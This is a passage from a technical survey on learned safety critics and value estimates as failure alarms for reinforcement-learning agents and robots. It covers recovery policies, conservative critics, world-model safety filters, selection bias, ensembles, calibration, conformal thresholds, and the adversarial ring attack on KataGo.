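*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) used essentially the same critic but responded differently to its warnings. When the predicted risk of a proposed action exceeds the threshold, a separate recovery policy, trained only to reduce that predicted risk, takes over. This lets the task policy concentrate on the task, but it still has to learn that its risky proposals make no progress. The researchers therefore recorded each outcome under the action the task policy had proposed, even when the recovery policy had acted instead. Without this relabeling, the agent rarely completed a task.

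Before training began, the critic received examples of failure, such as ones produced by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. For a task that required pulling a block out from among others without toppling any, it received 20,000 recorded steps, 363 of which contained a violation. Performance remained good with only 1,000 steps but declined with fewer.

The researchers compared their method with unconstrained learning and five earlier safe-learning methods on six simulated tasks, measuring the ratio of successes to violations. Their method's ratio was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's. It usually completed at least as many tasks as the alternatives, but fewer when a moving arm got in the way of the block. They also tested it on a physical surgical robot, which had to bring its tip within 2 millimeters of a target without touching plastic obstacles. There the ratio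 was about three times better, but the test had only two comparison methods and three runs of each.

Their supplementary results are especially useful for judging the critic as an alarm. For each violation that still happened, they recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control, which would mean the critic had raised the alarm. They tested one recovery policy that learned its actions directly and another that planned with a learned model of the environment.

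| Task | Violations already flagged, direct recovery | Violations already flagged, planned recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 72% | 58% |
| Pulling out a block | 95% | 98% |
| Pulling out a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Obstacle avoidance on the surgical robot | 0% | Not tested |

In most of the accidents that still happened in the simpler simulated tasks, the critic had flagged the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent the accident. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that such a critic could call a human supervisor instead. On the physical robot, the critic had flagged none of the collisions that still happened. The percentages understate the critic's sensitivity, because they leave out accidents that it flagged and the recovery policy prevented. But they also count warnings that came only one step before the collision, which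 may have been too late to help.

The settings used on the surgical robot gave very little warning. With a discount factor of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.05, even an inevitable collision triggers the alarm at most five steps ahead. A higher discount factor would give earlier warnings, but when the researchers plotted the critic for their navigation tasks, high discount factors spread the predicted risk so widely that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

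### Overestimating risk on purpose

A critic that underestimates the risk of an untried action will let the agent try it. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore trained the critic to err on the side of caution. They added a term to its loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = α · (E_data[Q] − E_policy[Q]) + ½ · E_data[(Q − target)²]

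Q is the predicted risk, and the squared term trains it in the usual way to match targets from the safety critic's equation. E_data averages over the recorded actions, and E_policy over the actions the current policy would choose in the same states. Minimizing the loss lowers the predicted risk of recorded actions and raises that of the policy's current choices. The weight α sets how strong this effect is.

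The size of the correction is easy to work out for a critic that stores a separate number for every state and action. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q = target + α · (π/β − 1)

where π is the probability that the policy chooses the action and β is its frequency in the data. Suppose α is 0.05 and a fast turn with the glass has a target risk of 0.10. If the policy now chooses the turn 30% of the time but only 10% of the recorded actions were fast turns, the predicted risk rises to 0.20. If the percentages are the other way round, it falls to 0.067. The critic is therefore cautious on average over the policy's choices, but it can underestimate the risk of actions that the policy has become less likely to take.

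The researchers also proved an upper bound on the probability of failure after each update of the policy:

P(failure) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε/(1 − γ)²

Here χ is the failure rate the designers will accept, and ζ is the error in estimating the previous failure rate from a limited number of runs. Δ is the critic's average overestimation, δ limits how far one update can change the policy, and ε is the largest average change in risk that the new policy's choices cause in any state. The bound holds with high probability.

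The last term can make the bound useless. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the term equals 14, while a probability can't exceed 1. The overestimation Δ would have to be about 0.14 to cancel the term. Designers can increase Δ by raising α, but they can't measure it without knowing the true risk, which the critic is supposed to estimate.

The experiments are better evidence than the bound. They covered five simulated tasks: steering a point around traps, steering a car around traps, pushing a block without toppling it, pushing a block without leaving a marked area, and walking on four legs. Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary learning algorithm, the same algorithm with a penalty for failures, an earlier constrained method, and an ensemble of critics adapted from *Leave no Trace*. They report failure rates up to 50% lower than with earlier safe-exploration methods,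 with similar or better task rewards. Stricter limits on failure slowed learning. Even with the accepted failure rate set to zero, the agents failed quite a few times early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate.

### The accidents that teach the critic

Results like these often leave out failures that occurred while training the critic or recovery policy. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a method that trains walking and running agents with the help of a ready-made recovery controller, includes an unusually complete count. During the controller's training, a simulated two-legged runner fell 168 times, a simulated four-legged one called Ant fell 17,723 times, and the Go1, a four-legged robot, fell 5,469 times. Even when all of these falls are added to a single later training run, the method's total is lower than ordinary PPO's by a factor of 21.3 for the runner, 2.0 for Ant and 2.8 for the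 Go1.

Later runs can reuse the same controller, so the effort of producing it is spread over more runs. The falls also happen in simulation or in a controlled rig, where they do little damage. The approach is worthwhile when failures during practice do little harm, but it can't be used for accidents that nobody can stage safely or simulate well.

### Safety filters inside a world model

Much of the recent work combines learned critics with the worst-margin method from control engineering. This method needs a safety margin, a measure of how close the system is to failure, which is hard to write down for failures such as spilling a bag of sweets. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) instead learned the margin from pictures in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*.

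They began with a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state and predicts how that state will change after each action. They then trained a classifier on latent states from images labeled safe or unsafe, such as pictures of spilled sweets. The classifier's output is positive for safe states and negative for failures, so it can serve as the margin. They applied the discounted worst-margin rule to runs predicted by the world model, so the critic could learn about spills without the robot causing more of them. In operation, a safety policy takes over when the value indicates that a failure is about to become unavoidable.

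Because this filter relies on the best-case risk, it doesn't intervene until the last moment when the safety policy can still help. That leaves no extra time for a person to respond.

The method was first tested on a simulated car with only three state variables, for which the correct answer could be calculated. Later tests used a simulated arm working among objects that could topple, and then a physical arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. The filter achieved an F1 score of 0.984 (F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and 1 is perfect). It reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. On the physical arm, the filter corrected a human operator whose movements would have spilled the Skittles, and it didn't interfere with a policy that already performed well. It also worked with bags and backgrounds of new colors. The Skittles trials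 with a human operator were demonstrations, so they don't establish an accident rate.

According to Nakamura and colleagues, the filter can only try to avoid failure in the robot's "representation of the world". Suppose a robot carries glasses, half of them full and half empty, and its world model discards the water level. If a fast turn spills a full glass 40% of the time and never spills an empty one, the best possible forecast from the latent state is a 20% chance of a spill for both. A filter with a 10% threshold would needlessly block the turn with empty glasses, and one with a 30% threshold would allow it with full ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures how much unnecessary caution this loss of information causes. It compares three ways to add safety labels: training a classifier on top of a finished world model, using the labels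 to train the world model itself, or training a separate encoder on the labels alone.

A world model can also wrongly predict that a dangerous action will turn out well. The critic trained on its predictions then becomes overconfident, and the filter steps in too late. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes comparing the model's predictions with what the robot then observes. When recent errors are larger, the filter considers a wider range of possible latent states and acts on the lowest safety value in that range. Checking only whether the critic differs from its own training targets can miss the problem, because both may match the same faulty predictions.

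Another extension, *AnySafe* (2025), lets people change what counts as a failure after training. Its filter takes an image of the situation to avoid as an additional input. During training, images from the world model's own data served as possible constraints, so a new constraint doesn't require a new critic.

### Learning on a physical robot

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) also used a recovery policy, for robots that learn on real hardware. Their critic outputs a predicted risk and a measure of how little evidence supports it. If either number is too high, the recovery policy takes over. This policy learned from recordings of people steering the robot out of near-failures by remote control. Recovery is hard to practice safely on hardware because the robot would have to practice close to failure.

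Shithil and Liu tested the system on two simulated manipulation tasks and on a physical arm inserting a USB plug, under familiar and altered conditions. It had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than recovery-based learning without the uncertainty measure, and the highest final success rate of the methods tested. The wide range suggests the benefit depends heavily on the task. They state that the system cannot guarantee zero violations, because both the critic and the recovery policy learn from limited data.

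### When every action looks unsafe

If every available action exceeds the threshold, a learned shield must still choose one. Doing nothing is also an action, and a walking robot that freezes in mid-step may fall. The formal shield of Alshiekh and colleagues avoids this problem as long as its abstraction is correct, because it keeps the agent out of every state that might have no safe action.

Srinivasan and colleagues choose the least risky of the sampled actions. In their experiments, these actions typically steadied the robot, which limited how much reward it could earn for the rest of the run. Bharadhwaj and colleagues sample up to 100 actions and also fall back on the least risky one. This fallback is common because their threshold is low: (1 − γ) times the gap between the accepted failure rate and the last observed one. With γ = 0.99, an accepted rate of 3% and an observed rate of 1%,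 an action passes only if its predicted risk is at most 0.02%. If the observed rate rises above 3%, the threshold becomes negative and no action can pass.

Recovery-based systems hand control to a recovery policy without requiring its action to pass the threshold. Eysenbach and colleagues' system lets the reset policy try a set number of times, then asks a person to intervene. With one attempt on the puck task, their agent needed 64% fewer hard resets than with ordinary training. Allowing four attempts cut hard resets by a further factor of 2.5, but it also reduced the reward by up to a quarter, because a stuck agent learns nothing from trying again.

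When the critic rejects every action, the best response depends on why. In a real dead-end, it is better to limit the damage or call for outside help. If the critic overestimates the risk, taking the action it rates least risky slows progress but does little harm. In an unfamiliar state, the critic's ranking of the actions may be as unreliable as its risk estimates, so choosing the action with the lowest estimate offers little protection. The critic's output alone doesn't distinguish these cases, which is a good reason to alert a person whenever no action passes.

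### Repairing a critic after a missed failure

An accident that the critic failed to predict is also new training data. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) describes a way to correct the critic and the policy together. A counterexample is a starting state from which the policy ends in failure. A search program can look for counterexamples in advance, or operators can collect them from accidents.

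Suppose the robot always drops the glass when it starts with its back to the door, but the critic gives this starting state a positive value, meaning safe. The method first retrains the critic until the value is negative. It then retrains the policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the critic's value for that state at or above zero. Finally, it runs the new policy from the same state. If the glass still breaks, the critic's value is wrong for the new policy, and the method repeats both retraining steps. Once all the known counterexamples are gone, it searches for others.

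The critic makes the policy easier to correct. Without it, training would require simulating complete runs after every small change to the policy to see whether the runs had become safe. The training signal would also have to pass back through every step of those runs, which tends to make the signal unstable.

The process can return to an unsafe policy. After the policy changes, the critic is retrained on the new policy's behavior and may start to rate the old, unsafe policy as safe. The next update can then restore the old policy. Boetius and Leue propose keeping the earlier unsafe runs among the cases that the critic must classify correctly.

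If the search program is certain to find a counterexample whenever one exists, a policy is safe from every starting state once the search finds none. This guarantee comes from the search, not the critic. The repair process may never finish, and it assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Boetius and Leue left experiments for future work, so it is unknown how often the repair succeeds or how many rounds it takes.

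An operator who only wants a better alarm could repair the critic and leave the policy unchanged. The critic would then flag the accidents it had missed, but it might still miss similar ones. Lowering its values for the missed accidents could also cause false alarms in harmless situations that resemble them. The operator would have to measure both effects on runs not used in the repair.

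## When can the estimate be trusted in unfamiliar situations?

A critic's forecast is reliable in a new situation only if its training covered similar situations with known outcomes. In other situations, the critic still outputs a forecast, which can be wrong even at high confidence. One Go program, for example, predicted a win with over 99% confidence during most of the games it went on to lose. Engineers can reduce such errors by combining several critics, recalibrating the critic's forecasts, or withholding scores for unfamiliar inputs. All of these methods miss some errors, especially those that every available critic shares.

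### Forecasts that rest on other forecasts

Suppose the robot's safety critic learned from 10,000 recorded trips, all at walking pace, and a new policy would have the robot run around a corner. No recording contains a fast turn, so the critic has to extrapolate from slow ones. It might predict a 3% risk when the true risk is 60%.

Temporal-difference learning then spreads the error backwards, because each target depends on the critic's estimate for the policy's next action. The 3% estimate lowers the predicted risk of the approach to the corner, then of the corridor before it, until the whole route looks safe. More training on the same recordings doesn't help, because none of them shows what a fast turn does to the glass.

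Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list such missing actions among the causes of inflated value estimates. They also describe a feedback loop. When training raises the estimate for one state and action, it tends to raise the estimates for similar ones, including those for the next state. The training target is computed from the next state's estimate, so it rises too, and the values can grow without limit.

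An agent that is still learning by trial and error will eventually take an action whose risk its critic underestimates, such as a fast turn that breaks a glass, and the outcome will correct the critic. A critic that learns only from fixed recordings, or whose training stopped before deployment, never gets this correction. Bharadhwaj and colleagues partly compensate for this by training the critic conservatively, which raises the predicted risk of actions that the policy favors but the data rarely contain.

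### The selection effect

Even a critic that is right on average tends to underestimate the risk of the chosen action when a system uses its scores to pick the safest one. Suppose ten possible actions each have a true risk of 25%, and the critic's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The lowest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true risk, so the action a filter picks will have an estimated risk of about 10% on average instead of 25%. The gap grows with the number of candidates, from 0.56 standard deviations for two actions to 2.51 for a hundred.

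Rejecting every action that scores above a 10% threshold doesn't solve the problem. A single candidate gets through 7% of the time, but with ten candidates the chance that at least one gets through is 50%, and with a hundred it is 99.9%. An action passes only if the critic underestimates its risk by at least 15 points. Sampling more candidates is meant to help the filter find a safe action, but when none exists, it mainly raises the chance that an unsafe one passes.

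Real errors are rarely independent. If a critic's estimate for one fast turn is wrong, its estimate for a slightly faster turn will probably be wrong in the same direction, so a hundred similar candidates may behave like only a few independent ones. This correlation makes the effect smaller, but the effect disappears only if the errors are identical.

Choosing the highest of several noisy value estimates tends to overstate the true value. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* calls this the optimizer's curse or maximization bias, and gives an example with two moves. Moving right ends the task with a reward of 0. Moving left leads to a state with many actions, whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. Moving right is better, but with ten actions on the left and one sampled reward for each, the highest estimate will average about 1.44. The agent would need roughly 240 samples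 of each action before that average fell below zero. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) describes the same bias for costs, where choosing the minimum makes future costs look lower than they are.

Gaps in the data can cause overestimates, just as random noise can. In an experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), all ten actions have the same true value in any given state, but the learner fits each action's value from a different set of sampled states. The ten fitted curves differ, and the highest is often above the true value.

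*A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) points out that the bias can also build up over successive updates. For example, a critic for the best-case risk takes the minimum over actions at every step. If each minimum is too low by 0.02 and the discount factor is 0.9, the underestimate approaches 0.18 over a long chain of states.

A critic is a less reliable alarm if its scores also influenced which actions the policy takes. Training pushes the policy towards the actions that the reward critic rates highest, including those it overrates. If that critic is later used as an alarm, the policy will tend to take actions for which its forecast is too optimistic. A separate safety critic that only monitors a finished policy avoids this bias because it plays no part in choosing the actions.

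The standard remedy is to choose the action with one critic and evaluate it with another. In the example with ten actions, an independent second critic would estimate the chosen action's risk at 25% on average, which is correct, and would put it below the 10% threshold only 7% of the time. *CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate critic to review the value of a selected action and keeps the lower of the two values. The equivalent for a safety critic is to keep the higher of the two risk estimates. This is deliberately cautious and will cause some false alarms.

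### Confident forecasts in lost games of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's network includes a critic that learned to estimate the probability of winning from games the program played against itself. The program also searches ahead before each move. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines.

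The researchers trained an attacker by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move even on a fast home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

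KataGo's own forecast gave almost no warning. It typically put the probability of winning above 99% for most of the game, then fell sharply, often just one move before the capture. An alarm based on this forecast would have sounded too late to save the stones. In some games, the forecast fluctuated widely before settling on a loss.

Both sides can see the whole board, so the critic didn't lack information. The attacker's critic, trained on games of this kind, made less confident forecasts that changed much more slowly. Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations on a board with a ring and on the same board with one stone changed to break the ring, and found clear differences in a few channels of a late layer. A probe might be able to use those differences, but its designers would first have to know that rings are a problem.

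Similar errors occur without an attacker. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a textbook problem in which Black has to save a group of stones by first letting White capture some of them. In one position, the network gave White a value of 0.99, where 1 is a certain win. The study calls the network's estimates for this problem inaccurate and suggests that the pattern may have been too rare in the training data.

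### Later defenses against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a version released the following May. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against defended versions, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defenses. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training the program to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined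 both types of network, but tested the result only against the original attacker, in games that began with a ring already on the board.

| Defense | Games lost to the original attacker | Games lost to a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | A few percent | 42% at 65,536 visits |
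| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |
| Combined network | 24%, against 70% for a purely convolutional one | Not tested |

These defenses all worked fairly well against the attack their designers already knew, but every one that was tested against a new attacker failed. The new attackers mostly used rings with a different shape or different stones inside. According to Tseng and colleagues, humans find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but the networks' training didn't carry over from one to the next. Another attacker, which didn't use rings, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

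Critic repair based on known failures, such as the method of Boetius and Leue, may have the same weakness. The win rates measure how badly a critic can fail when an opponent searches for its weaknesses. They are weak evidence about ordinary accidents, because a robot in a living room usually has no such opponent.

### Calling for help in new environments

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, studied a milder kind of unfamiliarity. They trained agents on a limited number of game levels and tested them on new levels from the same distribution, where only the layout changed and the dangers and rules stayed the same.

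The first game was a grid of 5 by 5 squares with one goal and one square of lava. Agents that had mastered their training levels still walked into the lava on new ones, even after training on 1,000 levels. Two changes made this much rarer. One was to average the value estimates of nine independently trained networks. In one new level, a single network gave the highest value to stepping into the lava, but the average of all nine did not. The other was to add a blocker, a classifier trained to recognize actions that lead straight into lava. The blocker seems to have been overcautious, since agents that used it solved fewer levels than ordinary agents when trained on more than 100 levels.

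Averaging didn't significantly reduce accidents in the second game, CoinRun, where the agent runs and jumps over lava to reach a coin. The researchers suspect this is because a bad jump in CoinRun lands the agent in the lava several steps later, whereas in the grid the agent dies one step after its mistake.

They then tested whether the value estimates could at least tell the agent when to call a person. Their alarm score was

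U = αμ + βσ

where μ is the average of five agents' value estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are weights. On 1,000 new levels, including the standard deviation improved the prediction of a fall in the next step for agents trained on only ten levels. It helped less when the agents had trained on 25 levels, or when the alarm had to predict falls up to ten steps ahead.

The alarm was most accurate just before the fall, but an agent in mid-air is already in a dead-end, and a person who takes over its controls can't save it. To be useful, the alarm would have to sound before the jump, and predictions that far ahead were much harder.

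### What disagreement between critics misses

An ensemble is a group of critics trained separately on the same task. Its members usually agree where they had plenty of data and differ where they had to extrapolate, so disagreement is a sign that a situation is unfamiliar. Averaging their estimates also weakens the selection effect. With five critics whose errors are independent, the bias from choosing among ten actions falls from 1.54 to 0.69 standard deviations of a single critic's error.

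But the estimate of each critic i consists of three parts:

estimateᵢ = truth + shared error + own errorᵢ

The spread between critics depends only on their individual errors, because a shared error moves all their estimates by the same amount. Suppose a robot approaches a glass door that all five of its critics treat as an open doorway. They might predict risks of 2%, 3%, 2%, 4% and 3%. The spread, measured as the standard deviation, is less than one percentage point, which looks like strong evidence of safety, but the robot hits the door. Zou and colleagues make the same point about their pair of critics, so they set a minimum uncertainty that applies even when the critics agree closely. This protects against small shared errors, but not against one as large as treating a glass door as an open doorway.

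Go programs can share an error even when their networks differ considerably. Human players have used the ring attack to beat several other strong programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which other groups had trained. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer had a different architecture and learned only from its own games, yet it had the same weakness. All of these programs learned through self-play, which rarely produces such rings. An ensemble of them might well have agreed on the wrong forecast. The attacker's critic was less confident because it had learned from different games, so training critics on different data may be more useful than starting them from different random numbers.

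### Correcting the scale

If a critic's numbers are consistently too high or too low, operators can correct them by comparing forecasts with outcomes, but for long tasks they may have to wait a long time for the outcomes. In *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, van der Laan and Kallus (2025) propose a check that needs only one further step of each run. They call a value estimate v Bellman calibrated if

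v(S) = E[R + γ · v(S′) | v(S)]

Across all states S that received the same estimate, the reward R plus the discounted estimate for the next state S′ should equal that estimate on average.

Suppose that at 1,000 different moments, a critic predicted a 10% risk that the glass would break. One step later, the glass has broken in 40 cases, which count as a risk of 100%, and the critic's average forecast in the other 960 is 12.5%. The average across all 1,000 cases is 16% (leaving out the discount), so 10% was too low. The method replaces 10% with 16% and corrects every other risk level in the same way. It then repeats the calculation with the corrected forecasts, because the 12.5% came from the uncorrected critic.

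This test is deliberately weak. A critic can pass it and still be badly wrong about individual states, as long as the errors cancel out among states with the same score. Van der Laan and Kallus prove a bound that separates the two problems:

value error ≤ √C / (1 − γ) × (calibration error + refinement error)

The refinement error is the error that remains even after converting the critic's scores into values in the best possible way. C measures how far the policy's future states drift from those in the calibration data, and equals 1 if they don't drift. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front is at least 100, so a small calibration error alone guarantees very little.

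Recalibration can reduce only the calibration error, because it gives the same correction to all states with the same score. If KataGo's critic gives 99% both to a winning position and to one with a doomed ring of stones, recalibration will change both to the same new number. In ordinary games, where such rings are rare, the 99% may be well calibrated.

In one simulation, the rewards changed to 1.5 times their old level plus 2. Recalibrating on just 100 samples from the new conditions reduced the squared error of the value estimates by 37%. This was an easy case because the same simple formula changed every reward. On a benchmark with a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the best version of the method cut calibration error by 21% to 23%. The squared gap between individual estimates and their one-step targets didn't change, so the estimates became more accurate on average within each score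 level but no better at distinguishing one state from another.

Dorka and colleagues use actual returns to correct a critic while it is still learning. After at least 1,000 steps, their method compares recent forecasts with the rewards the agent then collected, and adjusts a single setting that raises or lowers all later training targets. This works well if rewards arrive frequently. If the robot breaks one glass a month, an operator would need many months of breakage data to see that the predicted risk is too low. Both methods also need data from the new conditions, so neither can correct the critic's first forecast there.

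### Refusing to score unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also measure how far the current input, or the activations it produces, is from the training data. If the distance is too large, the monitor withholds its risk estimate and reports that it has no reliable forecast. At least one hospital warning score works this way, and Shithil and Liu's robot system switches to a recovery policy when little evidence supports the critic's estimate.

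Refusing is safer than guessing if a sensible response follows, such as a person checking the situation. Frequent refusals are disruptive, though. If a monitor checks the robot 100 times per trip and wrongly refuses 3% of the time, independently at each check, it will interrupt 95% of trips. Refusals usually come in clusters, so the real figure would be lower, but even a low refusal rate per check can interrupt too many trips to be practical.

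Distance from the training data is also an imperfect sign of danger. A new carpet may look very unfamiliar but be harmless. In Go, a single stone can decide whether a ring is closed, so a doomed position may look almost identical to a safe one. Wang and colleagues found a clear difference between KataGo's activations for two such positions in one layer, but the activations were similar in the layer just before it. A monitor that measured distance in that earlier layer could easily accept both positions.

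### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a method for setting an alarm threshold without assuming that the critic's risk estimates are correct. Suppose the robot makes nine successful trips, and the operator records the highest predicted risk during each one: 6%, 8%, 9%, 11%, 12%, 15%, 17%, 22% and 31%. The operator then sets the alarm to sound above 31%.

If the next successful trip takes place under the same conditions, its highest risk is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all ten trips. The chance that it comes first, and so causes a false alarm, is 1 in 10. This is true even if the critic's numbers are all ten times too low, because only their order matters. In general, for n successful runs and an accepted false alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest peak, where

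k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 runs and a limit of 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest peak. With nine runs, the limit can't be set below 10%, because the formula would then require a tenth peak.

The 10% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of trips the operator might have recorded. With nine trips, there is a 13% chance that the threshold is low enough to cause false alarms on more than 20% of successful trips. With 99 trips, the rate will usually be between 4% and 16%.

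Many systems use a band, with a different threshold for each stage of a run, because some stages are normally riskier than others. The operator has to fit the band to whole runs. If 20 independent stages each had a 5% false alarm rate, 64% of successful runs would set off at least one alarm. One solution is to choose the band's shape from some successful runs, then widen it until it fully contains the required share of other successful runs.

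The guarantee doesn't limit missed failures, because the method uses no failed runs. An alarm that went off at random on 10% of trips would meet the 10% limit on false alarms, but it would also catch only 10% of failures. How many failures the alarm catches depends on how well the critic separates them from successes. A band fitted to KataGo's ordinary wins would probably not have flagged most of its losses to the attacker until the last moment, because KataGo's forecasts in those games looked like its forecasts in games it won.

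The limit on false alarms also no longer applies when conditions change. Suppose a shiny new floor raises the critic's forecast by 10 percentage points on every trip without making the glass more likely to fall. The forecasts for two of the nine original trips would then exceed 31%, so false alarms would roughly double. If the floor lowered the forecasts instead, there would be fewer false alarms but more missed breakages. A change to the policy or the critic can have the same effects.

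The operator can restore the limit by recording new successful trips on the new floor. Nine are enough for a limit of 10%, but they must include trips on which the old alarm would have stopped the robot. If the operator keeps only the trips that finished without an alarm, the highest peaks will be missing, and the threshold will drop each time the operator resets it. Someone therefore has to let the robot continue through some alarms, preferably while it carries an empty plastic cup.

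## How well do value estimates foresee failures in robots?

Value estimates can help tell failing robot runs from successful ones while the robot is still working, even on tasks the predictor never saw in training. In the most detailed comparison, from 2026, the best predictor for each robot and policy had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.86 on these unseen tasks. That is well above guessing, but an alarm based on such a predictor would miss many failures or interrupt many good runs. Some detectors that don't predict success do about as well or better.

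### Robots with a clear record of success

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the mug in the microwave", and outputs the robot's movements. Its tasks usually have a visible end state, so every run can be labeled a success or a failure. In LIBERO-10, a simulated benchmark of ten long household tasks, the simulator ends a run as soon as the task succeeds and records a failure if the robot hasn't succeeded after 520 steps.

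Labels for physical robots are harder to automate. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 models that process images and text could judge 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing gives 0.5). None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depends on whether two parts made contact. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to label the attempt a success, so a value estimate trained on their labels would be too optimistic. Clean labels for physical robots therefore still depend on people.

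### From asking for help to a general detector

Many robot policies learn by copying demonstrations, which requires no rewards and so trains no critic. Gokmen, Ho and Khansari (2023), in *Asking for help*, approximated a value function for such policies and used it to predict failures, so that the robot could ask a person for help. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues class this as a task-specific detector. A robot that follows any instruction would need a new detector for every task.

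*SAFE* replaced these with a single detector for many tasks. The paper found that a policy's internal features indicate success and failure in similar ways across tasks, so it trained the detector on some tasks and tested it on others. The detector has two versions. The recurrent version keeps a memory of the run so far and learns to predict the final outcome at every step, which makes it a value estimate trained by the Monte Carlo method. The feedforward version processes each step separately and adds up its scores over the run. The total can trigger an alarm, but it isn't a probability, and it can't fall if the robot recovers.

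### Testing temporal-difference training

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues kept these inputs and networks but trained the networks to match their own next forecast instead of the final outcome. They tested four policies (OpenVLA, UniVLA, π0 and π0-FAST) on LIBERO-10, with 500 runs each. They also used *SAFE*'s published recordings of two physical arms, with 532 runs of OpenVLA on a WidowX and 780 runs of π0-FAST on a Franka. They averaged the results over 21 different splits of the tasks into seen and unseen.

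The length of a simulated run can reveal its outcome, because successful runs stop early and failed ones continue to the time limit. The researchers therefore measured AUROC only up to the length of the shortest run for each task. No run ended before that point, so the predictors had to rely on what the robot was doing.

The table shows AUROC on unseen tasks. In each cell, the first number is for training on final outcomes and the second is for temporal-difference training.

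| Policy and robot | Recurrent, internal features | Feedforward, internal features | Recurrent, action probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.690 → 0.651 | 0.650 → 0.601 | 0.723 → 0.727 |
| UniVLA, simulated | 0.681 → 0.643 | 0.697 → 0.667 | 0.544 → 0.702 |
| π0, simulated | 0.650 → 0.829 | 0.805 → 0.721 | Not available |
| π0-FAST, simulated | 0.859 → 0.855 | 0.855 → 0.844 | 0.825 → 0.834 |
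| OpenVLA, WidowX arm | 0.700 → 0.708 | 0.714 → 0.706 | 0.671 → 0.730 |
| π0-FAST, Franka arm | 0.567 → 0.684 | 0.588 → 0.512 | 0.533 → 0.574 |

Temporal-difference training helped the recurrent predictor a lot in two cases, the Franka arm and the simulated π0. It made little difference in two others and reduced AUROC by about 0.04 in the remaining two. The feedforward predictor got worse in all six cases. (The version in the table is an ordinary classifier, because the original's running total can't be compared with a probability. The original did best of all on the WidowX arm, at 0.832.)

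Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between splits. For the simulated π0, the standard deviation across splits was 0.21 with the old training and 0.11 with the new. The results therefore depend about as much on which tasks are in the test set as on the training method.

The predictors in the last column used only the probabilities that the policy assigned to its possible actions, not its internal features. Temporal-difference training improved these predictors in all five cases. Customers of a closed model could use this method if the interface reveals those probabilities, but they would still need recorded runs with known outcomes for training. Simple averages and maximums of the same probabilities, without any training on outcomes, had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.63 on unseen tasks.

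The Franka results deserve extra weight even though they are the lowest. Each Franka task has 30 successful and 30 failed runs, so a predictor that only recognized the task would have an AUROC of 0.5. The Franka AUROC of 0.684 must therefore come from differences between runs of the same task. The simulated tasks differ in difficulty, so recognizing a hard task may account for part of the higher numbers there.

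The method also needs plenty of failed runs to train on. In one simulated test, AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.83 when the researchers kept all the failed runs in the training data, 0.77 when they kept 30% of them, and 0.59 when they kept 10%. A reliable robot rarely fails, so its operators would have to collect many runs or cause failures on purpose.

### How closely calibration tracked detection

Predictors with a lower (better) Brier score usually had a higher AUROC. The rank correlation between the two was −0.69 across all the trained predictors and ranged from −0.65 to −0.88 for individual combinations of policy and robot.

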